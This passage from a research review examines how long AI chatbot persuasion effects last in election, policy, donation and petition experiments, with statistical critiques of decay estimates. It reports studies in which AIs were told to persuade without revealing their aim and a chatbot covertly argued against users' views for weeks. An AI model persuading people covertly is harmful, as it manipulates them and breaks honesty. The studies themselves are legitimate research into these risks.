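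The referees did not examine this question closely. Nai and Vargiu wrote that they could not comfortably evaluate the simulations and asked for a replication specialist or statistical expert to look at them. The researchers thanked them and updated their code repository. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that accompanied the article, Vargiu and Nai (2025) say that about one-third of the effect persisted, and treat this as evidence that the shifts were not fleeting. News Central TV also reported that a third of the effect remained in the United States and about half in Britain. The American figure comes from the regression, so the two are comparable only if the British one was calculated the same way.

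### News, memory and vote choice at follow-up

If counter-arguments weaken the effect of persuasion over time, the effect should fade faster among people who follow the campaign. The follow-up survey asked participants how much attention they had paid to news about the candidates, from 0 to 100. For candidate preference, b was an estimated 0.003 lower for each point of attention. That makes a difference of 0.3 between the two ends of the scale, nearly as large as the average coefficient. But the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and for Harris supporters' ratings of their likelihood of voting, b rose slightly with attention. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the campaign eroded the effect.

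The researchers also asked people what they remembered of the conversation. Changes lasted somewhat better among those who recalled something than among those who recalled nothing, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Both analyses use the change regression, so they too may partly reflect rethinking and noise that persisted.

One direct comparison did show a significant difference six weeks later. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.0 percentage points higher (0.4 to 5.5) among those who had talked with the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI, almost as large as the immediate effect of 3.1 points. People were randomly assigned to the two AIs, so the rethinking problem does not affect this comparison.

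The vote choice result is still fragile. The researchers had not preregistered vote choice as an outcome, and it was one of many they examined. To account for the number of outcomes, they calculated q-values, which are used to limit the expected share of false positives among significant results. The q-value for vote choice was 0.050, exactly at their threshold.

Right after the conversation, the pro-Trump AI had raised Trump's share by 2.2 points compared with the pro-Harris AI, but at follow-up the difference was practically zero (0.04 points, −2.6 to 2.6). If both the Harris and Trump estimates are accurate, the additional Harris voters must have come from people who would otherwise have abstained, chosen a third party or declined to answer, because Trump lost almost no votes. Alternatively, the Harris estimate may be too high by chance and the Trump estimate too low. The two estimates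 average 1.5 points at follow-up, compared with 2.6 immediately after the conversation.

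## British policy issues after a month, and smaller studies over weeks

Too few Americans returned after the election experiment to show how much of the AI's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues had roughly ten times as many returning participants in their 2025 British experiments, and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Only the first of their three experiments had a follow-up. Each participant discussed one of ten policies, such as cutting British carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Most then had another conversation, about one of almost 700 policies. The outcome was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100: how much the participant supported the policy, thought it was a bad idea, and expected it to have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating so that a participant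 who agreed with every statement would not be counted as a supporter.

On the ten policies, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. Each group's effect below is relative to people who had a neutral conversation or read a non-political text.

| | Effect right after (pp) | Effect a month later (pp) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten policies | 8.8 (8.0 to 9.6) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
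| Conversation, almost 700 policies | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| 200-word message, ten policies | 6.1 (5.0 to 7.2) | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

The share of each effect that remained after a month is estimated less precisely than the effect itself. Based on the published standard errors, the intervals for that share are very roughly 24% to 48% for the conversations about ten policies, 32% to 52% for the conversations about almost 700 policies, and 23% to 76% for the message. All three effects are still clearly above zero at one month.

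The calculation adjusts for people's first rating and compares the treated and control groups at both times, so the matching American figure is the 26% from Lin and colleagues' direct comparison, not the 34% from their regression.

### Who came back after a month

About two-thirds of participants seem to have returned, based on the degrees of freedom in the supplement, which depend on the number of people in each analysis. That is roughly 7,060 of 10,700 people for the ten policies and 19,070 of 28,500 for the longer list. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated both effects from the same returning participants.

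The third of participants who did not return after a month could still have kept less of the change than those who did. If they kept none, the lasting effects would fall to about 2.1 and 2.5 points, or 24% and 28% of the immediate effects. The supplement's tests for unequal dropout cover the first session, when fewer than 4% left. Unequal dropout could bias the results more at one month, when a third of the sample was missing.

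A debriefing at the end of the first session may also have influenced the follow-up. The researchers told participants that the messages came from an AI they had designed to persuade, and that it could be wrong. They also encouraged participants to reflect on any change in their views. People who never learn that an AI tried to persuade them might keep more of the change after a month than these participants did.

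Before the debriefing, participants saw their old and new ratings together and had to explain the difference in writing. This could have made the change last longer, because explaining a new opinion in their own words helps people remember the reasons for it, and seeing the new rating makes it easier to repeat.

### The conversation's lead over a short message

Right after the session, people who had talked with GPT-4o were 2.9 points closer to its position than people who had read its message. A month later the gap was 0.1 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.02). The standard errors imply an interval of roughly 1.8 points either way around that estimate, so a small lasting advantage for conversation is possible.

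The remaining effects of the message and the conversation were about the same size in points. The conversation retained a smaller share of its initial effect because that effect was larger, so comparing the shares alone would make the message look more durable.

One possible reason is that people concede more to a persistent partner than to a text out of politeness, and take it back later. Another is that they forget most of the facts. GPT-4o could present many more facts in a conversation than in a 200-word message, but people may remember only the best two or three after a month, and the message probably contained those too. The averages fit both explanations.

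The comparison is slightly biased toward the message because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, and some, such as appealing to the participant's moral values, worked worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. A conversation that used only the best strategy might have remained more persuasive than the message.

### Persuasion before AI

Researchers measured how long persuasion lasts well before chatbots existed, with very different results. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign to randomize when his advertisements ran in different parts of the state. Daily polls showed a large rise in support the week the advertisements ran, but little of it remained a week or two later.

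The effects of written arguments have lasted longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, asked people to read opinion pieces and questioned them again over the following month. At the end, the effects were still clear, at roughly half their initial size. The effect of GPT-4o's 200-word message lasted about as well, so the British data don't suggest that an AI's written arguments lose their effect faster than a columnist's.

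The best-known case of durable persuasion is a field experiment in Miami, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016). Canvassers talked with voters at their doors for about ten minutes, either about prejudice against transgender people or about recycling. The conversations about prejudice made voters more accepting of transgender people for at least three months.

That result is hard to compare with the British one because Broockman and Kalla first measured attitudes three days after the conversation, when the change that fades fastest may already have gone. Suppose an effect is 9 points immediately, 4.5 points after a few days and 3.6 points after a month. A researcher who first measures the effect immediately reports that 40% remains after a month, while one who first measures it a few days later reports 80%. Broockman and Kalla also presented their surveys as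 unrelated to the canvassing, which gave participants less reason to please anyone, whereas the British researchers asked their questions on the screen right after the conversation.

Most AI studies have only one follow-up, so they cannot show whether the decay continues. If the British effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would remain after three or four months. The later experiments with expert persuaders, where some of the effect remained after ten months, suggest that the decay slows.

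### Does effortful thinking make change last?

Psychologists have long argued that opinions last when people think carefully about the arguments for them. The standard account is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, people who weigh the arguments connect the new opinion to things they already know, which lets them rebuild it later. If they instead rely on a cue, such as how confident the speaker sounds, they have no such connections to use once they forget the cue. Costello and colleagues used this idea to explain why people's doubts about conspiracy theories lasted.

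If the model is right, the effect of a conversation should last longer than that of a short text, because a conversation demands more thought. Participants who talked with GPT-4o about the ten policies wrote 7.5 messages on average, while those who received the 200-word text only had to read it. Yet only the extra persuasion from the conversation disappeared. The British conversations also took about as long as the conspiracy theory conversations, nine minutes against eight, so their length does not explain why one effect faded and the other did not.

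This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, but the readers may have thought about the policy almost as hard as the talkers. Everyone in the British experiment first had to describe in detail why they held their view, and afterwards had to explain any change.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo in Canada, argues that attitude change lasts because of the thinking a conversation provokes. People who vividly remembered their conversation with the AI had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This could be because people's own thoughts matter more than the AI's words, but it could also be because changing one's mind makes a conversation more memorable.

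Researchers would have to randomize participants' effort to settle the question. They could distract some participants during the conversation, or ask only half to write an explanation afterwards, and then compare how much of each group's attitude change remains a month later.

### Smaller studies that report little decay

In several smaller studies, the effect barely faded. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* is the most carefully controlled of these. Of 400 Americans, half spent twelve minutes discussing intellectual humility with GPT-4.1, and the rest talked with it about health care, firefighters or pets. After two weeks, the effect was about 3 percentage points, the same as on the first day. By then, 13% of the treated group and 14% of the control group had missed at least one survey.

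This outcome was unusually easy to sustain, however. The AI taught participants that humble people know the limits of their knowledge, are open to opposing views and revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. The questionnaire then asked them to rate statements such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." Anyone who remembered the lesson would know which answer looked best, and few people would hear arguments against humility over the next two weeks. The study did not test whether participants actually revised their beliefs more readily.

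In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured moral judgment. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules (deontology) and another to reason from consequences (utilitarianism). Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed all 20 with one of the AIs a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks.

In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater good, so the two principles conflict. In the other half the harm is not worth it, and both principles reject the act. The researchers used these two kinds of answers to calculate separate scores:

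U = (share of acts rejected when the principles agree) − (share rejected when they conflict)

D = (share rejected when they conflict) / (1 − U).

U measures attention to consequences, and D measures attachment to rules. Someone who rejects 90% of the acts when the principles agree and 50% when they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.

The study began with 160 people. Thirty-four did not complete all three sessions and two more were excluded, which left 124. Random assignment took place in the second session, so dropouts could make the groups unequal only if they left afterwards.

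Lyu and colleagues describe the decay over two weeks as slight. The averages they report, in units of about one standard deviation, show a mixed picture:

| | Gap between the two AI groups right after | Gap two weeks later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to rules | 0.90 | 0.52 | 58% |
| Attention to consequences | 0.94 | 0.77 | 82% |

A loss of two-fifths in two weeks is more than slight. The 95% interval for the later gap in attachment to rules runs from about 0.17 to 0.87, so the share of the original gap that remained could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

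The researchers also conclude that utilitarian change is more stable than deontological change, but their results don't support this. The score fell by 0.23 after the talks with the deontological AI (p = 0.017) and by 0.16 after the talks with the utilitarian AI (p = 0.116). The researchers base their conclusion on the first fall being statistically significant and the second not, but the difference between the two falls is far too small to show this in groups of about 60.

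No group in this experiment answered without an AI. A separate experiment with 274 Americans did include such a group, and each AI moved people about 0.6 units toward its own principle relative to that group, so drift alone does not explain the immediate effect. That experiment had no follow-up and did not measure whether the change lasted. In the two-week study, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the AI. Some may have remembered their verdicts, so new dilemmas would have better tested whether their principles had changed.

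### How a small study can make a change look permanent

People's opinions drift between surveys, which makes a lasting effect harder to detect than an immediate one. In the British data, after adjusting for people's first ratings, the standard deviation of their answers grew from about 12 points right after the session to about 18 points a month later.

Imagine a study with that much noise and only 50 participants, 25 in each group. The immediate effect is 10 points, of which 4 truly remain after a month. The standard error at follow-up is

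18 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 5.1 points,

so an effect counts as statistically significant only if it measures at least 10 points. About one such study in eight will reach that threshold by luck, and every one of them will seem to show that the effect has not faded at all, or has even grown. If the other seven go unpublished, or mention the follow-up only in passing, the published record will suggest permanent change where 60% has disappeared.

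Dividing a sample into many groups causes a related problem. In the Waterloo thesis, an AI based on GPT-3.5 argued for legal kidney markets or free trade with one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative. The follow-ups came after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Only the narrative arguments still had an effect at seven weeks, but the combined effect of all the arguments persisted at eighteen weeks.

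Chance can easily produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that stories last and other arguments fade. Suppose all four kinds of argument have the same lasting effect of 4 points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2.5 points. Exactly one of the four will then be significant 38% of the time. Their average has a standard error of 1.25 points and will be significant 89% of the time. The thesis found no evidence that the kind of argument affected how persuasive the AI was. The combined result is more informative. It suggests that some effect lasted eighteen weeks, which is a long time, but a significant result does not show how much of the original change was left.

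### Repeated conversations

All of these studies measure what is left after a single session. A person who uses a chatbot every week may hear its arguments again before the previous effect has worn off, and the British figures do not show what happens then. If 40% of an effect remains after a month and the decay is steady, about 81% remains after a week. Suppose each weekly conversation adds a fresh 9 points. After the fourth, the total is

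9 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.65 + 0.53) ≈ 27 points.

If the later conversations only refresh the same arguments, the total stays at 9. An experiment with one conversation is compatible with either outcome.

Carrillo and colleagues collected data on repeated exposure in *Talk2AI*. Their Italian participants discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, with ten turns in each conversation. The AI was more of a critic than an advocate, and had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and never let them change the subject. On-screen cards encouraged participants to demand details, argue back and question the AI's certainty.

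Researchers cannot add up the participants' weekly ratings of how far their views had changed. Someone who answers 30 in all four weeks may have changed their view four times, or changed it once and reported the same change each week. A companion question about how strongly people still held to their original arguments is better for tracking a trend. If those answers fell week after week, the conversations might be weakening people's convictions, but so might thinking about the same topic for a month. The study had no control group to separate the two effects.

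The study is more informative about whether people will keep talking to an AI. The people who registered could have held more than 10,000 conversations, but they started 5,214 and completed all ten turns in 4,447. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* points out that nobody knows whether people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside an experiment.

Researchers could test whether persuasion accumulates by randomly assigning people to one, two or four persuasive conversations and filling the remaining weeks with neutral conversations. They would ask everyone the same policy questions before the first week and a month after the last.

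## AI against expert persuaders, measured again up to ten months later

The longest follow-up in AI persuasion research so far compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people conversed in writing with a persuasive AI, a human persuader or a neutral AI. In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants back. Right after the conversations, AI had been clearly more persuasive than every group of humans. By September, most of its effect and most of its advantage over the humans had disappeared.

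### The immediate contest

Three of the four experiments measured attitudes. Participants discussed one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age, keeping the monarchy or returning the Parthenon Marbles. The outcome was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The active control was a chat with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuasive AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed all of them to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

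The human persuaders in the first experiment were 132 ordinary Prolific workers, 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the ten policies and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

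| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp, 95% interval) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

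Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

The AI's lead depended on how much it could write. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

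Lack of room on the scale could by itself explain why AI's lead was smaller among people who already agreed with the policy (3.7 points, against 8.7 among those who agreed less). Suppose that, wherever a person starts, AI closes 11.6% more of the distance to 100 than a human does. The lead is then

0.116 × (100 − 25) ≈ 8.7 points

for a person who starts at 25, but only 3.7 points for one who starts at 68. AI would be the better persuader by the same proportion in both cases. The data can't show whether this is what happened, because people who already agree may also have less to learn from a long list of facts.

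### Five to ten months later

Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 later re-rated the policies they had discussed. The median wait was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the one with canvassers.

| | Right after (pp) | At follow-up (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 (not detectable) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

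The retained share for AI is 1.9 / 12.9, or about 15%. Dividing the ends of the interval by the same 12.9 points gives a range of roughly 3% to 26%. Some of the change probably lasted, but the experiments don't establish how much.

If everyone who changed their view had moved by 40 points, an effect of 12.9 points would mean that about 32 people in a hundred had changed their view by the end of the conversation. An effect of 1.9 points would mean that about five in a hundred still held the new view months later.

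Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the later effects with the same regression as the immediate ones and replaced only the outcome:

later rating = group + first rating + policy + number of earlier conversations,

with further terms for differences between individual persuaders and between individual participants. The group term compares people whom the software had randomly assigned to different partners. The result therefore doesn't depend on how far each person moved during the conversation, which was the weakness of the change regression in the US election experiment.

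The formula includes the number of earlier conversations because participants could return for several sessions. The 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, about four each. Within one experiment every session was about a different policy, but a person could get the same policy again in a later experiment. Someone who had a neutral chat in the first experiment, and so counted as a control for the pension age, might have discussed the pension age with an AI in the next one. That later conversation could not affect the first measurement, but it would narrow the gap between the groups in September 2026. If this happened often, the true lasting effect is somewhat larger than 1.9 points.

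AI kept 15% of its effect and humans only about 5%, but these figures are too imprecise to show that AI's persuasion lasts better than people's. If the human persuaders had also kept 15%, their effect at follow-up would have been 1.1 points, 0.7 points above the measured 0.4. A difference of that size could be due to chance, because the standard error of AI's lasting effect, calculated from its interval, is also about 0.7 points, and the human estimate is unlikely to be much more precise.

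The AI's lead shrank much as GPT-4o's conversations lost their advantage over its 200-word message within a month. In both cases, the more persuasive side had delivered far more information, and people may have remembered only the best few reasons. Neither project tested this directly. A follow-up that compared the AI at full speed with the AI limited to human speed would come close to testing it, because only the amount of text would differ.

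### Who answered, and what the researchers had planned

About 69% of participants returned, similar to the share who returned after only one month in the 2025 experiments. If the other 31% had kept none of the change, AI's lasting effect across all participants would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

Unequal dropout between groups is a bigger threat to the comparison than the overall dropout rate. It had already appeared in the first sessions, where fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human partners. The researchers checked for its effect with a method called Lee bounds, and AI's immediate lead remained. The method removes the highest or the lowest answers from the group that lost fewer people, until both groups have lost the same share, and then compares them again. A lead of several points easily remains after this trimming when only about 5% of people have left.

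An effect of 1.9 points is much easier to overturn. If 70% of the AI group and 67% of the control group came back, the method would remove the top 4.3% of the AI group's answers to even out the groups. If answers spread around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 18 points, as they did in the 2025 data after a month, this would lower the AI group's average by about 1.7 points, leaving an effect of about 0.2 points. The supplement includes attrition checks for the follow-up. These are reassuring only if they show that the return rates were very close or that the people who didn't return resembled those who did.

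The researchers preregistered the four experiments but not the follow-up. Without a public plan, a team can choose the date, the analysis or the way of combining experiments after seeing some of the results, or leave a disappointing outcome unreported. This is less of a worry here because the follow-up used the preregistered models, the team invited every participant, and the result weakens the claim in the paper's title. The team still had some freedom in how it pooled people who had waited five months with people who had waited ten. The interval of 0.4 to 3.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, so a modest change in the analysis could make the lasting effect statistically insignificant, but would be very unlikely to make it large.

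### A £1 bonus for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving each participant a £1 bonus after the conversation and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. The control group talked with an AI about something non-political and then had the same chance to give.

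Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus (about 21 pence per person), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6% (about 7 pence). An earlier version of the paper put these effects at 17.2% and 6.4%, and some commentary still uses that version. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, quotes that version's statement that AI was "nearly 3x more effective". With the revised figures, AI's effect is slightly more than three times the canvassers'.

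The ratio is much less certain than the lead in pence. In the earlier version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. If their true effect were 3 pence, AI's 21.3 would be seven times as large, and if it were 12 pence, less than twice as large. In the same version, six more people in every hundred gave something after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. AI's lead therefore seems to have come more from larger gifts than from additional donors. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result, because the people who gave after talking with the AI may differ from those who gave after talking with a canvasser.

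At the follow-up, a median of 4.5 months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

A second donation tests whether persuasion lasts in a different way from a second rating. When people rate a policy again, they report their current attitude, and persuasion has lasted if that attitude is still different. A donation is complete once made, so the 21 pence from the first session reached the charity whatever the donor thought in September. For the second donation to be higher too, the conversation had to cause another act, without a new appeal and in people who might feel they had already done their part. Someone could think better of Save the Children than before and still keep the second pound. A person who has given once may also give again from habit, without remembering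 any argument.

The donation follow-up was also less sensitive than the attitude follow-up. The interval that the earlier version gave for AI's immediate effect, 11.3 to 23.1 points, implies a standard error of about 3 pence. With that precision, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least

2.8 × 3 ≈ 8.4 pence,

or about two-fifths of the original 21.3. If donations had kept the same 15% as attitudes, the lasting effect would have been 3.2 pence, and the follow-up would probably have missed it. The result rules out a strong habit of giving. It does not show that donations fade faster than opinions.

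For many purposes, a persuader only needs someone to act once. A fundraiser who collects a one-time gift loses nothing if the donor's enthusiasm fades a week later, but one who signs people up for monthly donations can lose later payments, because donors can cancel.

### Fast at first, then slow

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation was left after one month. If 38% survived each month, the share left after ten months would be

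0.38¹⁰ ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006%.

The rate of loss must have slowed. At a constant rate, less than a thousandth of a point would remain of a 12.9-point effect, but the measured figure was 1.9 points. The shorter wait in the canvasser experiment does not explain the difference. Even after five months, a constant rate would leave only 0.8% of the effect, and the interval for the measured share starts at about 3%.

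The decay must have slowed a great deal after the first month. The effect lost 62% of its original size in that month, then fell from 38% to 15% over the next nine, an average loss of about 10% of its remaining size each month.

This calculation combines two projects that tested different policies as well as waiting different lengths of time. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o using a mixture of persuasion strategies, some of them weak, while the later figure comes from newer models that all relied on information. The later results alone would fit a steady loss of 17% a month, which would also leave about 15% of the effect after ten months. But 83% would then have remained after the first month, about twice the share in the 2025 experiments. Both projects tested British adults with text conversations, the same kind of three-item scale and a neutral control group, so a difference that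 large is unlikely, though possible. Comparing the canvasser experiment after five months with the others after ten would be a cleaner test, since a steady loss of 17% a month would leave 39% after five months.

The average effect can slow down even if nothing about any single memory does. Imagine that 70% of the immediate effect consists of things that fade quickly, such as politeness toward the partner and half-remembered statistics, and loses 85% of its size each month. The other 30% consists of reasons that people have made their own, and loses 7% a month. After one month, the total is

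0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.93 ≈ 0.38.

After ten months, the first part is gone and the second has shrunk to about 15% of the original total, so both figures match. The two parts could equally well be two groups of people, one that soon forgets the conversation and one that keeps thinking about the subject.

Two measurements can't determine the whole curve. The table shows the share of the effect left under three assumptions, each starting from 38% after one month:

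| Months after the conversation | The same loss every month | A slow, steady loss after the first month | A loss that keeps slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 11% |

The last column shows the effect if it loses a quarter of its remaining size each time the waiting period doubles, a pattern that resembles the forgetting curves in psychology. The measurements rule out the first assumption but not the other two. The predictions from those two would differ by less than a point on the rating scale after 20 months, which is too little for a survey of this size to detect.

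How quickly the effect fades probably also depends on the outcome measured. The effect on intellectual humility in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* had not visibly faded after two weeks, and the doubts about conspiracy theories persisted after two months. A rule of thumb from British policy questions, such as a third of the effect remaining after one month and a seventh after ten, should not be applied to other kinds of beliefs.

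### What remains of AI's lead over people

The experiments show that AI was better than skilled humans at changing what people said about a policy within minutes of a written conversation. By the follow-up, AI's lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5, even though it had gone from being 1.8 times as persuasive as humans to nearly five times as persuasive (1.9 points against 0.4). The later ratio means very little, because the human effect can't be distinguished from zero. The difference in points is the better guide to what either persuader could achieve, and both had little effect after several months.

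The comparison also required canvassers to type, though they usually work face to face. The platform disabled copying and pasting for everyone and prevented human persuaders from composing a reply while they waited. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also increased the speed advantage that AI's lead depended on. In the Miami field experiment, ten-minute conversations at the front door changed attitudes for at least three months. The 0.4 points therefore measure the small lasting effect of a typed conversation with a stranger, and human persuaders may do better in other settings.

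Most public discussion has relied on the immediate results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, takes them as evidence that AI is superhuman at persuasion on paper, and asks why so little of it is visible in elections. Tadepalli's answer is that participants in experiments have agreed to listen, while voters have not. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

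Fading further reduces an effect already limited by the low reply rate. If 1.7% of the voters on a list reply, and the chatbot moves each of them by the full 12.9 points, the average across the list rises by 0.2 points. Several months later, with 1.9 points left for each person who replied, the average would be 0.03 points above where it started. A campaign can avoid much of this fading by holding the conversations in the last days before the vote, but its opponents will be competing for voters' attention then too.

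A persuader could also keep renewing the effect. Because people may talk with AI many times, Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether further conversations would sustain or increase the effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested one form of repeated exposure in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

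The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Repetition could still be effective, since the hidden arguments appeared only when a user raised the topic, so many people may have seen few of them, and nobody in the experiment had an openly persuasive conversation every week. But the result suggests that ordinary chatbot use alone would not sustain an effect as large as the one in the contests with experts.

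## Real petitions and donations: when attitudes and actions part ways

A signature stays on a petition even if the signer's change of opinion fades within weeks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether an AI could get people to sign petitions, and whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They collected 8,000 responses from British adults in September 2025 and another 9,950 in March 2026. These came from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 must have taken part in both experiments.

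### From the conversation to the petition

Software assigned each participant one of eight issues, each paired with a real petition and the organization behind it. For example, the Woodland Trust was urging governments to protect trees, and Refugee Action wanted to lift the ban on work for people seeking asylum. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organization on 7-point scales, then had a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI. The researchers had instructed the persuasive AIs to get participants to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

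Participants then rated the petition and the organization again, and the petition opened in a separate window. Only completed signatures counted, and the software passed each signer's name and email address to the petition's website.

The researchers also measured several acts involving money:

| Measure | Experiment | What participants could do | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | First | Give the organization any part of a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 | The money given |
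| Clicking | First | Earn the organization £0.03 per click, up to £3 | Time and boredom |
| Switching | First | Move the money raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator | None |
| Allocation | Second | Send £0.25 to the organization, to GiveWell or to neither | None |

The clicking task takes less effort than it appears to. If a click takes a second, raising the full £3 takes 100 seconds, which is worth about 33 pence at the £12 an hour that participants earned. Switching and allocation require no sacrifice, so they are better evidence of which organization people prefer than of what they would give up for it. They can still show something that a donation can't, such as whether a person who has come to care about farm animals nevertheless thinks GiveWell would use the money better than the group running the petition.

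### A large effect on signing and a small one on ratings

AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI raise money for Save the Children, it increased gifts by about a fifth of the bonus, but that AI argued for donating, while the AIs in the petition experiments argued for signing.

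Attitudes changed little. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 1.7 points on the 7-point scale, the rise was about a quarter of a point, or 4 points on a 100-point scale. The British policy conversations had moved people by about 9 points on the 100-point scale.

Researchers usually worry that people say more than they do, but here the act moved further than the attitude. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 50 percentage points, so an effect of 19.7 points is at least

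19.7 / 50 ≈ 0.39 standard deviations,

more than twice the effect on support. One likely reason is that many participants already agreed with causes such as protecting trees or reducing child poverty, and had simply never signed anything about them.

The control group saw the same petition, but nobody explained it to them or urged them to sign. The experiments had no group that read a short text asking for a signature, so they can't separate the effect of a conversation with an AI from the effect of any direct request.

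Much of a message's effect on behavior can come from the plain request it contains. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied text reminders for COVID-19 boosters among 314,824 patients of a Californian health system. Of those who received no message, 12.4% got a booster within four weeks. Text messages raised that share by 1.1 percentage points on average, and most of the more elaborate messages did no better than a simple reminder.

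The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points between the petition experiments is also hard to interpret. The second experiment used newer models, two new issues and prompts designed to get people to act, and about a third of its participants had been in the first. Any of these differences could have contributed.

### The strategies that changed minds and the ones that got signatures

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the AI one of eight strategies:

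| Strategy | What the AI tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions |
| Implementation intentions | Have the person plan when, where and how they would act |
| Identity labeling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Obtain a series of increasingly specific promises |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
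| Information about the issue | Supply facts and expert findings about the cause |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action can achieve |
| All combined | Use any or none of the other strategies |

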